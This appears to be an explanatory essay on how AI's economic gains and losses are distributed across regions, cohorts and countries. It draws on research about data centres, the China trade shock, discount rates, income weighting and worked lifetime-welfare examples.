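Oxford Economics expects AI to strengthen hubs such as New York, San Francisco, London and Beijing, while industrial and rural areas fall behind because they have less talent and lower exposure to AI, according to Caixin Global. Within Beijing, however, *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026) finds that neighbourhoods with higher exposure in 2018 had slower wage growth over the next six years, even though educated people kept moving in. Wages there peaked in 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out, so AI can't have started the decline, though it may have prolonged it.

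An exposure score doesn't measure gains or losses, so a region with a given score could see either. *The Urban-Rural Divide in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) acknowledges that regional data cannot follow individual workers and only partly capture migration and commuting. A city's score may include the jobs of people who live and spend their pay in the suburbs, and profits earned in the city may go to shareholders on another continent. If good pay attracts newcomers, rents rise.

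Suppose AI raises office pay in a city by g = $5,000 a year. People move in until the advantage has shrunk to m = $1,000, which isn't enough to make anyone else move. Each 1% rise in population adds ρ = $300 to yearly rents and takes ω = $100 off yearly pay. The population then grows by

(g − m) / (ρ + ω) = 4,000 / 400 = 10%

Rents rise by $3,000 and pay ends up $4,000 higher instead of $5,000. Of the original $5,000 per worker, landlords get $3,000, employers get $1,000 through lower pay, and a worker who rents keeps $1,000.

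| Resident | Pay | Rent paid or received | Net gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25, office worker, rents | +$4,000 | −$3,000 | +$1,000 |
| 45, office worker, owns a home | +$4,000 | $0 | +$4,000 |
| 65, retired, rents | $0 | −$3,000 | −$3,000 |
| 65, retired, owns a home and lets out a flat | $0 | +$3,000 | +$3,000 |

If moving were free (m = 0), rents would rise by $3,750 and the 25-year-old would gain nothing. If builders could add homes easily, so that ρ was only $100, rents would rise by $2,000 and the population would grow by 20%. The 25-year-old would still gain only $1,000, because more newcomers would hold down pay. At a 5% yield, an extra $3,000 of rent also adds $60,000 to the price of a home. This helps an owner who sells and moves somewhere cheaper, but hurts anyone buying a first home.

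When a region declines, these effects reverse. Lower rents partly offset renters' losses, while homeowners lose wealth and may no longer be able to afford a home where the jobs are.

### Places recovered from Chinese imports, but displaced workers did not

The most detailed evidence on how regions adjust comes from trade. In *Places versus people*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) linked US employment records for individual workers to census data and followed the workers from 2000, just before China joined the World Trade Organization, to 2019. They compared commuting zones (groups of counties that share a labour market) with more and less exposure to import competition. The table shows the effect of one standard deviation of extra exposure, in percentage points. Job changes are relative to the working-age population in 2000.

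| | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | −0.84 | −1.38 |
| Other jobs | +0.52 | +3.49 |
| All jobs | −0.32 | +2.11 |
| Employment rate | −1.36 | −0.98 |

By 2019, the places hit harder had gained more jobs than other places, but a smaller share of their residents was working, though the margin of error on that difference just includes zero. Fewer people had left, and newcomers had arrived. Most of the new jobs went to adults who had been too young to work in 2000 and to immigrants taking their first American job. More than half of the net gain was in the lowest-paid third of jobs.

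People who had worked in manufacturing in 2000 mostly stayed in the same area. For each standard deviation of exposure, by 2019 they were 1.6 percentage points less likely than similar workers elsewhere to hold a job in another area, 1.2 points less likely to work in local manufacturing, and 2.5 points more likely to have some other local job. Workers from the lower two-thirds of the pay scale were also less likely to reach a high-paying job. The number of residents aged 65 and over grew by 3 to 9 points more than elsewhere, depending on the method. Autor and colleagues suggest, but do not test, that pensions and Medicare paid for much of the new local work in health care.

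Manufacturing employment fell mainly because firms hired fewer young men without degrees, not because existing workers left. This resembles the drop in junior hiring in today's payroll data. Earlier studies cited by Autor and colleagues found that the trade shock also cut local tax revenue and public services, which can make a town less attractive to new employers. The shock's benefits, such as cheaper goods, reached shoppers everywhere.

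AI may harm particular places less than factory closures do. Factories cluster, so one closure can remove a town's main employer. Almost every town has bookkeepers, receptionists and customer service staff, and the cities most exposed to AI have many other kinds of employer. Towns that rely on a single call centre or back office would be exceptions.

A more evenly spread loss also has drawbacks. Moving won't help a displaced bookkeeper if bookkeepers are losing work everywhere. Researchers could miss the loss, because comparing regions, like comparing occupations, leaves out effects they all share.

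### Data centres

A data centre is unusual among AI investments because it has a clear location. Much of the argument about jobs concerns when and where they are created. A consulting arm of Brazil's Getulio Vargas Foundation estimates that a 100-megawatt AI data centre would cost about R$25 billion and create 12,560 direct and indirect jobs during construction, but only 1,860 permanent ones, according to *Data Centers* (2026). That is about R$13 million of investment per permanent job. Scala Data Centers and Norgás commissioned the study.

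Such estimates usually come from input-output models, which multiply spending by typical jobs per dollar in each industry. According to *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026), the results are gross counts of jobs linked to the project, including jobs that electricians and builders would have had anyway. They also depend on how much of the money stays in the area. In a rural county with no electrical contractors, visiting crews will take much of the construction pay home. That may be one reason why Yue and Zeng (2026), in *Data centers benefit better-off cities and towns more than rural areas*, find that places with strong economies gain more.

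*Data Centers* argues that people should also count the jobs that computing capacity makes possible. That makes sense for a country but much less for a county, since a data center's customers may be a thousand miles away.

**Tax concessions.** Suppose a data centre worth $2 billion would owe 1% a year in property tax, or $20 million, and the county waives three-quarters of it. If the company would have gone elsewhere without the concession, the county gains $5 million a year. If it would have come anyway, the county loses $15 million a year, which might have paid for schools. Leaving aside jobs and other costs, the concession is worthwhile only if the chance that it brought the company to the county is more than 75%. The result therefore depends on the baseline, meaning what the company would have done without the concession, and the company knows far more about that than the county does.

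**Electricity bills.** Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, estimate that the growth in data centres between 2019 and 2024 cut the average US household's electricity rate by about 6%. In Virginia, where data centres use more than a fifth of all electricity, prices rose by close to the national average.

The explanation is that power grids have large fixed costs. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year to supply 10 billion kilowatt-hours, or 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Data centres then buy another 3 billion. If serving them adds $150 million to costs, the average price falls to 8.8 cents. If it adds $400 million, because power stations are scarce and new ones expensive, the price rises to 10.8 cents. Watten and colleagues warn that supply limits could reverse their result, and they expect data centres' share of US electricity to rise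 from 4.5% in 2024 to between 9% and 17% by 2030. Their data end in 2024, before much of the current boom. Their statistical method also relies on a rather weak predictor of where data centres go, the length of the interstate highways planned for each state in 1947. Two of the three researchers work at EPRI, a research institute that electricity companies largely fund.

Even when average costs fall, households may not see the saving. Burgess (2026), in *Data centers could lower your electricity bill. Will utilities let them?*, says that some utilities ask regulators for prices based on new costs and old sales. In the cheaper example above, dividing $1.15 billion by 10 billion kilowatt-hours instead of 13 billion would give a price of 11.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the utility would collect $345 million a year more than its costs. As with the accountancy firm, the saving may or may not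 be passed through to customers, but here a regulator decides that rather than competition.

**Grid investment that outlasts the boom.** A transmission line can last forty years, much longer than the chips it serves. Suppose a utility builds a $600 million line for a data centre and recovers the cost over forty years at 6% interest, which takes $39.9 million a year. While the data centre runs, it pays for the line, and each household saves $60 a year from cheaper power. The data centre closes after ten years with $549 million still owed on the line, and the utility charges the area's 500,000 households about $80 a year each for the next thirty. The table adds up the undiscounted effect on people who run their own household from age 25 and live to 85.

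| Age when the data centre opens | Saved while it runs | Paid after it closes | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | $600 | $800 | −$200 |
| 45 | $600 | $2,400 | −$1,800 |
| 25 | $600 | $2,400 | −$1,800 |
| 15 | $0 | $2,400 | −$2,400 |

An exit fee paid by the data centre's owner would change the result. The 65-year-old comes out ahead if the fee covers more than a quarter of the remaining cost, and the 25-year-old comes out ahead if it covers more than three-quarters. The 15-year-old breaks even only if the fee covers the full amount. The loss is also smaller if someone else can use the line. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) recommends that regulators separate reusable infrastructure from assets whose value depends on one developer or one very optimistic forecast.

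Seven large technology companies signed a White House pledge to protect ratepayers in March 2026. The Ratepayer Protection Act, which the House of Representatives passed in September, would only have state utilities consider making large customers responsible for the costs they cause (NPR, *AI data centers*, 2026). Nobody can yet say with much confidence how much of the cost households bear. Kreps (2026), in *Communities Should Capture the Benefits of AI Data Centers*, would rather have local officials bargain for better terms than turn projects away.

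Some of AI's local harms are never billed to anyone. *Who Pays for AI's Buildout?* (LeFlore, 2026) reports that xAI ran dozens of gas turbines to power its data centres near a mostly Black neighbourhood in Memphis, Tennessee, and that most of them had no air-quality permits for about a year. The area already led the state in emergency visits for asthma. Children who grow up there may have health problems from the pollution for decades, which neither a generational account nor a jobs estimate would record.

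### Gaps between countries

Fan and Nguyen (2026) value the time that AI currently saves at $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4% of the combined GDP of 86 countries, with a range from $1.6 trillion to $6.1 trillion. Their IMF working paper, *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, bases this on samples of conversations with Anthropic's model Claude, each matched to an occupation. The estimate is what the saved hours would cost in wages, not a rise in output.

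They also measure how far AI use leans towards well-paid occupations, on a scale where 0 is neutral and values near 1 mean that almost all use is in the best-paid occupations. The United States scores 0.49 and Tanzania 0.98. Professionals make up less than 5% of Tanzanian workers, so most people there have little direct contact with AI at work. The score fell in 53 of 110 countries between November 2025 and February 2026. The data cover consumer chats with one company's model, Claude, and leave out China. Claude has attracted unusually many programmers, so part of the change may come from a broader mix of users.

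Poorer countries may get AI quickly and still gain from it slowly, because machines and licences are easier to import than well-run firms. Imam and Temple (2026), in *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, find that countries in the lowest group for capital per worker have typically taken 16 years to leave it, compared with 44 years for those in the lowest group for total factor productivity.

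Countries that buy AI from abroad may also come to own less of their own capital. In simulations from *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), foreigners eventually own about 70% of such a country's capital if payments to AI suppliers stay a fixed share of output, and 82% if suppliers can raise their prices. Older households might still gain early on, as in the IMF's simulations for Asia, but their grandchildren would inherit much less of the country's capital. The ownership percentages are rough because the model behind them leaves out competition between AI-based firms and local ones.

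### Region and cohort together

Averages by region and by cohort can both show gains while one group loses heavily. In the next table, 60 of every 100 people live in a hub and 40 in a declining town. Each cell gives the change in lifetime consumption caused by AI, with the number of people in brackets.

| | Under 40 | 40–64 | 65 and over | Regional average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | +4% (25) | +5% (20) | +3% (15) | +4.1% |
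| Declining town | +2% (10) | −3% (15) | +3% (15) | +0.5% |
| Cohort average | +3.4% | +1.6% | +3.0% | +2.7% |

Every average is positive, but the town's older workers, who are 15 people in 100, end up worse off. They may lose their jobs with too few working years left to recover the earnings, and their houses may fall in value just when they need to move. Younger people in the town can leave or train for something else, and retired people have pensions and benefit from cheaper services.

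Results also depend on when an analyst sorts people into regions. If some of the town's older workers retire and newcomers take jobs in its hospital, the average pay of its workers could rise although no one's pay did. Analysts can avoid this by sorting people by where they lived before the AI transition and keeping them in that group even if they move. That takes records like those Autor and colleagues used, which follow the same workers for two decades. An ordinary household survey may include only a handful of 55-year-olds from any one town, too few to tell a 3% loss from no loss.

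## Discounting and adding up gains across generations

The overall average in that last table, +2.7%, treats a 1% gain as equally valuable whoever gets it. That is a value judgement, and a different one would give a different average. Anyone who turns a table of gains and losses into one verdict has to decide what a dollar in 2076 is worth today, whether a dollar for a shareholder counts as much as a dollar for a junior clerk, and how to count gains and losses that aren't monetary, which include some of the largest.

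### Two routes to a discount rate

One way to choose a discount rate is to start from interest rates. If people can save safely at 2% above inflation, a dollar today becomes $2.69 in fifty years, so $2.69 in fifty years is worth a dollar now. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) used this method in *Circular A-4* (2023), its revised instructions to federal agencies on weighing the costs and benefits of new rules. OMB averaged the real yield on ten-year government bonds over thirty years, which gave 1.7%, then adjusted for a different inflation index to reach 2.0%.

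Riskier investments earn more, and some analysts use those higher returns as the discount rate. OMB's companion guidance for federal programmes starts from a 2% rate and adds 0.45 times a risk premium of 2.5%, which gives 3.1%. The 0.45 measures how closely a programme's benefits follow the economy. A fund that supports workers displaced by AI would pay out most when the transition goes badly, so its factor would be negative. At −0.45, the discount rate would be 0.9%.

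The other route comes from Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician who in 1928 asked how much a nation should save. The Ramsey rule is

r = δ + η × g

Here g is the yearly growth of consumption per person. The weight on inequality, η, is the percentage by which an extra dollar loses value when the person receiving it is 1% richer. Pure time preference, δ, is the yearly rate at which well-being itself counts for less because it comes later. If consumption grows 2% a year and η is 1.4, next year's extra dollar is worth 2.8% less than this year's, before accounting for δ.

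The best-known dispute over these values concerns climate change. Nicholas Stern, who led a review for the British government in 2006, set δ at 0.1% and η at 1. With growth of 1.3%, that gives a discount rate of 1.4%. William Nordhaus, an American economist, set δ at 1.5% and η at 2, which with growth of about 2% gives a rate of 5.5%. Damage of $1 million a century from now counts as about $249,000 today at Stern's rate and $4,700 at Nordhaus's.

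### Faster growth and the weight on later cohorts

Under the Ramsey rule, the discount rate rises with consumption growth, g, so an AI boom raises it. The table shows what a dollar received in fifty years is worth today, with the discount rate in brackets.

| Values | Growth 1.5% | Growth 2.0% | Growth 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern: δ = 0.1%, η = 1 | 45¢ (1.6%) | 35¢ (2.1%) | 28¢ (2.6%) |
| δ = 0, η = 1.4 | 35¢ (2.1%) | 25¢ (2.8%) | 18¢ (3.5%) |
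| Nordhaus: δ = 1.5%, η = 2 | 11¢ (4.5%) | 7¢ (5.5%) | 4¢ (6.5%) |

If AI raises annual growth by one percentage point, the weight on a dollar for people alive in fifty years falls by 39% with Stern's discounting parameters and by 61% with Nordhaus's. Market interest rates would probably rise too, which would also lower the weight on future gains. In the model of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, an improvement in AI makes firms want more capital, which raises every rate of return and the real interest rate.

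The lower weight makes sense if later cohorts are richer, but g is an average. Suppose average consumption grows 2.5% a year while one group's consumption falls 0.5% a year because AI has taken over its work. With δ at zero and η at 1.4, that group's discount rate is −0.7%, so a dollar for its members in fifty years is worth $1.42 today. An analyst who applies the average rate of 3.5% to their losses counts the same dollar as 18 cents.

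A large boom causes a further problem, because the extra growth being measured also raises the discount rate. If people consume $50,000 a year now, in fifty years they would consume about $105,300 without AI, at 1.5% annual growth, and $171,900 with AI, at 2.5%, a gain of $66,600. With δ at zero and η at 1.4, that gain is worth roughly $23,500 today at the no-AI discount rate and $12,000 at the rate with AI. The first figure is too high and the second too low, because the first extra dollars go to someone on $105,300 and the last to someone on nearly $171,900. Discounting each extra dollar according to how much the person already consumes gives about $16,500. For changes this big, it is better to compute each cohort's well-being directly than to discount its money.

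Nobody knows which growth rate will occur, and this uncertainty lowers the discount rate for distant cohorts. Suppose the right discount rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. A dollar in a hundred years is worth 37 cents today in the first case and less than 1 cent in the second, or 19 cents on average. That average corresponds to a single rate of 1.7%, below the 3% midpoint. OMB adopted this reasoning for effects more than a few decades away. Its schedule, as summarized by the American Economic Association, starts at 2.0% and reaches 1.1% for effects between 2164 and 2172. For AI, this reasoning means that futures in which the boom fades and later people are poorer get most of the weight in the average.

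### Counting people less because they are born later

Most of the moral argument is about δ. People are often impatient about their own lives, but they bear the consequences themselves. Applying δ across cohorts counts one person's life for less than another's because it began later. At 1.5% a year, a child born in 2056 counts 64% as much as a child born in 2026 with an equally good life. At 0.1%, the later child counts 97% as much.

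Ramsey called discounting later well-being "ethically indefensible" and thought it arose "merely from the weakness of the imagination". The philosopher Derek Parfit made the fullest case against it in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which examines the reasons people give for discounting: later generations may be richer, predictions about them are uncertain, money invested now will grow, and we may owe more to our own children than to strangers. Each can justify an adjustment, but its size depends on the facts, and none justifies a fixed yearly rate. Parfit pointed out that at 5% a year, one death next year outweighs a billion deaths in 500 years. Stern largely agreed, and kept δ at 0.1% only to allow for the chance that humanity will not survive, which comes to about 10% over a century.

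Nordhaus replies that δ and η should together match the returns people actually earn and accept. If capital earns 5.5% and a government puts money into projects that return 1.4%, future people end up poorer than if it had put the money into ordinary investments for them. A δ near zero can also require too much sacrifice from people today, since gains to endless later generations can outweigh almost any present loss. Ramsey himself saw that his rule required far more saving than anyone would normally suggest.

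Nordhaus's point about returns is strong when a government is choosing between investments, but weaker when an analyst is judging an AI transition in which one cohort gains and another loses, because nobody is investing on the losers' behalf. A higher η can address the worry about excessive sacrifice, since it limits how much today's people give up for richer successors without making anyone's birth date matter. Ramsey and Parfit therefore seem to have the stronger argument for comparing cohorts. Even if we accept it, money is still discounted at a rate of η × g.

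OMB noted that some people consider it impermissible to discount the well-being of future generations, but it did not settle the question. It told agencies to begin by listing each year's benefits and costs without discounting.

### Money gains, weighted gains and consumption equivalents

The simplest way to add up gains is in money, with each dollar counting the same. OMB's 2023 version also allowed agencies to weight gains by income, with η set at 1.4:

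weight = (group's income / US median income)^(−1.4)

A dollar for someone on a quarter of the median income then counts as about $7, and a dollar for someone on twice the median as $0.38.

Suppose that, because of AI, a 65-year-old who consumes $80,000 a year gains $6,000 this year and a 25-year-old who consumes $40,000 loses $4,000. Their cohorts are the same size. The table adds up the two changes, counting the 65-year-old's dollars at face value.

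| Method | Aged 25 | Aged 65 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | −$4,000 | +$6,000 | +$2,000 |
| Weighted by this year's consumption | −$10,600 | +$6,000 | −$4,600 |
| Weighted by lifetime consumption, if the 25-year-old will average $100,000 | −$2,900 | +$6,000 | +$3,100 |

In the second row, the gain becomes a loss, as it would for any η above about 0.6. In the third row it becomes a gain again, because a 25-year-old on a low income today may still be richer over a lifetime than someone who is 65 now. The sum is positive if the 25-year-old's lifetime average is above roughly $60,000 a year. Lifetime consumption is the better basis for comparing cohorts, but it requires a forecast of how AI will affect young people's pay, which is the very thing in doubt. OMB's formula used annual income, but a footnote allowed lifetime income where the data exist.

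Since η appears both in these weights and in the Ramsey rule, an analyst should use the same value in both. A high η reduces the weight on losses to richer future cohorts and on gains to wealthy shareholders today. With Nordhaus's η of 2, a dollar for someone on a quarter of the median income counts as much as $16 for someone on the median. An analyst who discounts the future with an η of 2 but adds up today's gains dollar for dollar takes account of inequality between generations but ignores it within them.

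Adding up money can also hide a loss to the typical person. *Cohort Welfare Accounting with Incomplete Markets* (Morimoto, 2026) simulates a policy reform unrelated to AI. In the reform's first step, households gained on average, but the median household lost slightly. Over the full reform, people already alive lost on average and later entrants gained.

Consumption equivalents account for when in life people consume, which a sum of money does not. Output alone would mislead in Sachs and Kotlikoff's model, where it rises although later cohorts lose. Capital per worker can also mislead, since Kuhle (2026) proves in *Endogenous Fertility Waves and the Dynamics of Utility* that it can rise while cohorts' lifetime welfare falls. This happens only when the return on capital is below population growth, and an AI boom would probably raise that return.

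Consumption equivalents still have to be combined. A simple average of the percentages, as in the table of regions and cohorts, is roughly the same as setting η to 1. In the example above, the 25-year-old loses 10% of this year's consumption and the 65-year-old gains 7.5%, so the average is a loss of about 1%.

### When winners could compensate losers but don't

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. A situation is Pareto efficient if no such change is possible. Few large economic changes are Pareto improvements, so in 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a weaker test. A change passes the Kaldor-Hicks test if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they actually do.

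Suppose that without AI the old and the young each consume 50. With AI the old consume 80 and the young 40. The total rises from 100 to 120, so the change passes the Kaldor-Hicks test. If nobody can raise the 40 without lowering the 80, the result is also Pareto efficient. The young are still worse off than without AI. If the old hand over 12, they have 68 and the young have 52. This outcome is just as efficient, and both are better off than without AI. Efficiency therefore gives no reason to prefer one outcome to the other. In the career-ladder model of Asriyan and colleagues, later cohorts can also lose from an efficient transition.

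Discounting at a market rate applies the Kaldor-Hicks test over time. Suppose AI gives someone $20,000 now and costs someone else $100,000 in fifty years. At 4%, the later loss has a present value of $14,100, so the net present value is positive. The winner could put $14,100 into a fund today, which would grow to cover the loss. If nobody sets up the fund, the later person is $100,000 worse off. If a government waits twenty-five years before paying, it needs $37,500, nearly twice the original gain.

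Unpaid compensation matters more when the losers are not yet born. Living losers can vote, strike, sue or bargain for a share. They may also lose from one change and gain from the next, which is the usual defence of applying the Kaldor-Hicks test to many small decisions. An AI transition is a single large change, and people born after it have no earlier gains to set against their losses. A fund to compensate them would have to survive decades of legislatures that would like to spend it. However, later cohorts may be richer than today's winners even after the loss, in which case taxing the present to compensate them would transfer money from poorer people to richer ones.

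Parfit raised a deeper difficulty, known as the non-identity problem. A transition that changes where people work also changes whom they meet and when they have children. Most people born in 2056 with AI would therefore be different people from those born in 2056 without it, so none of them could say that AI had made their own life worse. Under a literal reading of the Pareto test, they could never count as losing. Cohort models avoid this problem by comparing whoever is born in 2056 in each case. This fits Parfit's view that, if the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live have worse lives than those who would otherwise have lived.

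The number of people may change too. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, AI raises fertility modestly because people are richer. Suppose 110 children are born instead of 100, and each has a lifetime well-being of 95 instead of 100. Total well-being rises from 10,000 to 10,450, while the average falls by 5%. An analyst who reports one of these figures should also report the other.

### Gains and losses without a price

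Many people use AI without paying for it, so their benefit barely appears in GDP or in a generational account. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this benefit in *What is Generative AI Worth?* They asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools for one month in exchange for money. Each person saw one offer, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The share who accepted at each amount gives a demand curve, and the area under it is the average value of access.

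| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average value per user, per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median value per user, per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Users aged 18–64 | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Total value per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the total at $183 billion by July 2026, with more users than in March but slightly less value per user. These sums far exceed the roughly $14 billion that consumers worldwide were expected to spend on such tools in 2025, which suggests that users keep most of the benefit.

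The total depends heavily on a minority of users who value AI highly. If every user valued AI at the March median, the yearly total would be about $16 billion instead of $172 billion. The estimate could be too low, since 12% of people turned down $500 and the calculation treats $500 as their limit. It could also be too high, because the payments were hypothetical. Nearly half of the users also used AI for work, so some of the value may already appear in their pay. Some of them may value AI partly because it helps them keep up with colleagues who use it, and that part of the value would disappear if everyone gave up AI at once.

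The estimate is harder to use for comparing cohorts. The total covers only people aged 18 to 64, so it leaves out today's retired people. Among people who use AI equally often, older people value it more, by about $6 a month for each standard deviation of age. But older cohorts may use AI less, so they don't necessarily gain more overall.

AI's health benefits could matter more than the benefits of chatbots. American agencies usually value a prevented death at $10 million to $12 million, based on what people will pay to reduce small risks. At that value, cutting someone's risk of dying this year by one in 10,000 would be worth about $1,100 to them. This method values saving a 45-year-old with forty years left the same as saving a 75-year-old with ten. Counting each year of life at $275,000 instead would value saving the 45-year-old at $11 million and the 75-year-old at $2.75 million, which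 would shift much of the measured gain from AI medicine to younger cohorts. OMB's 2023 guidance advised agencies to consider both methods and to use a higher value per year for older people.

Lost work is the hardest item to put a dollar value on. Suppose a translator earns $60,000 and likes the job enough to have done it for $50,000. If AI takes the job and the translator finds dull work at $60,000, income figures show no loss, but the translator is $10,000 a year worse off. Someone who hated the old job might be better off on lower pay. OMB recommends a break-even calculation when a value is missing. If a cohort gains $3,000 a year per person on everything else, and a fifth of its members lose work they valued, the cohort breaks even when those members lose an average of $15,000 a year each.

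### An official rule that changed twice

For two decades, American agencies followed a 2003 version of Circular A-4 that used discount rates of 3% and 7%. The 3% was the rate at which society trades present for future consumption, and the 7% was the average pre-tax return on private capital (American Action Forum, *Comments for the Record*). OMB proposed 1.7% in April 2023 and settled on 2.0% that November. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2025), the final version kept the optional income weights, with the requirement that agencies also publish unweighted results. On 31 January 2025, the executive order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (White House, 2025) directed OMB to revoke the new version and bring back the old one, which it did in February.

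Suppose a federal rule requires firms to keep training junior staff for work that software could do. It costs the firms' owners $1 billion now and raises workers' incomes by $2 billion in thirty years. The owners have twice the median income, and the workers have the median income.

| Version of the circular | Discount rate | Net benefit, equal weights | Net benefit, income weights |
|---|---|---|---|
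| 2003, and again since 2025 | 7% | −$737 million | Not used |
| 2003, and again since 2025 | 3% | −$176 million | Not used |
| 2023 | 2% | +$104 million | +$725 million |

The rule fails in 2022, passes in 2024 and fails again in 2026, although its effects are the same each time. The break-even discount rate is about 2.3%. The 2023 version also accounted separately for displaced investment, which was the reason for the old 7% rate, and suggested valuing each dollar of lost investment at $1.00 to $1.20. If the whole cost came out of investment and each dollar counted as $1.20, the equal-weight result would fall to −$96 million.

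The choice of discount rate affects lifesaving policies too. The White House's *Valuing the Future* (2024) uses the example of vaccinating children against the virus that causes most cervical cancer. About 0.7% of American women will develop this cancer, and it kills about a third of those who do within five years. If vaccination prevented all those deaths, which would have come forty years later, and each life were valued at $11 million, it would be worth about $11,500 per girl at a 2% discount rate, $7,800 at 3% and $1,700 at 7%.

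According to *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* (2025), most of the outside experts who reviewed the draft of the 2023 update thought its changes to discounting and distribution were ill-advised. The American Action Forum accepted that updating the old interest-rate calculation was defensible but had concerns about the result.

*Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's Social Welfare Function* raises a more specific objection to the weights, arguing that applying them to property losses could be very inefficient. For example, suppose a flood barrier costs median-income taxpayers $500 and saves $1,000 of property for a household on twice the median income. The barrier would fail a weighted cost-benefit test because its weighted benefit is only $379, even though the household could have paid for it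 and been $500 ahead. This is a good argument when the household can be asked to pay, but it has less force when the people who gain will die before the people who lose are born.

Equal weights have the opposite weakness because they make every pure transfer add up to zero. When share prices rise without higher dividends, young buyers lose what older sellers gain, and a standard cost-benefit analysis records no net effect. Speck (2026), in *Leiserson & Bryant*, excerpts an article in which Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center argue that the analysis the White House requires gives little useful guidance on many tax and transfer rules, and that those rules should be exempt from it. Much of an AI transition's effect on cohorts consists of pure transfers, and for these the undiscounted table of who gains and who loses is more useful than the total.

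## A worked account whose sign depends on the assumptions

Even a table without discounting depends on assumptions about what AI caused and who pays for it. The account below shows how much each assumption matters for one invented person. The dollar amounts are illustrative, not estimates.

A woman starts work at 25, early in an AI transition. For ten years she earns $4,000 a year less than she would have without AI, because good junior jobs are scarce. For the next thirty years she earns $3,000 a year more, because AI has made her work more productive. The amounts are after tax and in today's prices, and each year's loss or gain is counted at the end of that year. Before discounting, she loses $40,000 and then gains $90,000.

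### One change at a time

Her lifetime result in present value is

result = −4,000 × A(10) + s × 3,000 × [A(40) − A(10)] − c × A(40) + B / (1 + r)^30

A(n) = [1 − (1 + r)^(−n)] / r

Here r is the discount rate, A(n) is the value today of $1 a year for n years, s is the share of her later gains that AI caused, c is a yearly payment to support retirees, and B is an inheritance in year 30. In the first row of the table, r is 2%, s is 1, and c and B are zero. Rows may be off by a dollar because of rounding.

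| Case | Early loss | Later gains | Other | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount rate 2% | −$35,930 | +$55,119 | $0 | +$19,188 |
| Discount rate 5% | −$30,887 | +$28,312 | $0 | −$2,575 |
| 2%, half the later gains would have come without AI | −$35,930 | +$27,559 | $0 | −$8,371 |
| 2%, pays $1,000 a year for forty years to support retirees | −$35,930 | +$55,119 | −$27,355 | −$8,167 |
| 5%, inherits $60,000 of AI stock gains in year 30 | −$30,887 | +$28,312 | +$13,883 | +$11,308 |

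**Discount rate.** There is a good case for both 2% and 5%. OMB (2026) forecasts a real interest rate of 2.0% on 20-year and 30-year government bonds, which is roughly what a saver earns on safe assets. A young worker with no savings might have to borrow at 5% above inflation to get through the bad decade. Official rates also fall on both sides of her break-even rate. The US Environmental Protection Agency has returned to the 3% and 7% rates in the 2003 rules, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. She gains $9,600 at 3% and loses $9,200 at 7%.

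Her $3,000 is supposed to count only what AI adds, but most of the growth that forecasters expect would have come without AI. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), the median economist, AI company employee, policy researcher and skilled forecaster all expected US growth of 2.5% a year, compared with the usual forecasts of 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. If AI progress is rapid, the experts expect the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and they attribute about half of that fall to AI. An analyst who credits AI with half of a rise in pay is making the same sort of split.

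**Support for retirees.** The $1,000 a year counts as a cost of AI only if AI causes it, for example by moving income from wages to profits and shrinking the payroll taxes that fund pensions. Harris and colleagues think AI growth is unlikely to close the US deficit even in optimistic scenarios, so somebody will have to pay more or receive less. That supports including the $1,000, but the deficit would probably be larger without AI. If she would have paid $1,500 a year without AI and pays $1,000 with it, AI saves her $500 a year, which adds $13,700 to her account at 2% and brings it to +$32,900.

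**Inheritance.** The $60,000 assumes that her parents own shares and don't spend the gains on their own care. Many parents own none.

### Break-even values

British officials call a break-even value a switching value. They find it by setting the net value to zero and solving for one assumption while holding the others fixed. In HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026), a project with a £2 million initial cost has a net value of £582,000, so the initial cost could rise by 29% before the project stopped being worthwhile.

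For the share of her later gains that AI caused, at 2%,

s = 35,930 / 55,119 = 65%

She comes out ahead as long as no more than 35% of the later gains would have come without AI.

The discount rate takes one more step. Let x = 1/(1 + r)^10, the factor by which ten more years of waiting shrinks a sum. Her working life is four blocks of ten years, each worth x times as much as the same payments one block earlier. The result is zero when

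3 × (x + x² + x³) = 4

which gives x = 0.646 and r = 4.46%.

| Assumption | Starting value | Break-even at 2% | Break-even at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early loss per year | $4,000 | $6,136 | $3,667 |
| Years before the gains begin | 10 | 13.5 | 9.4 |
| Later gain per year | $3,000 | $1,956 | $3,273 |
| Share of later gains caused by AI | 100% | 65% | None |
| Yearly payment for retirees | $0 | $701 | None |
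| Inheritance in year 30 | $0 | Not needed | $11,129 |

At 5%, she loses even with all of the later gains and no payment to retirees, so no smaller share or larger payment would let her break even.

Each break-even value depends on the other assumptions. The break-even discount rate is 4.5% in the first case. It falls to 0.6% if AI caused only half the later gains and to 0.9% if she pays for retirees, and it rises to 6.7% if she inherits the $60,000.

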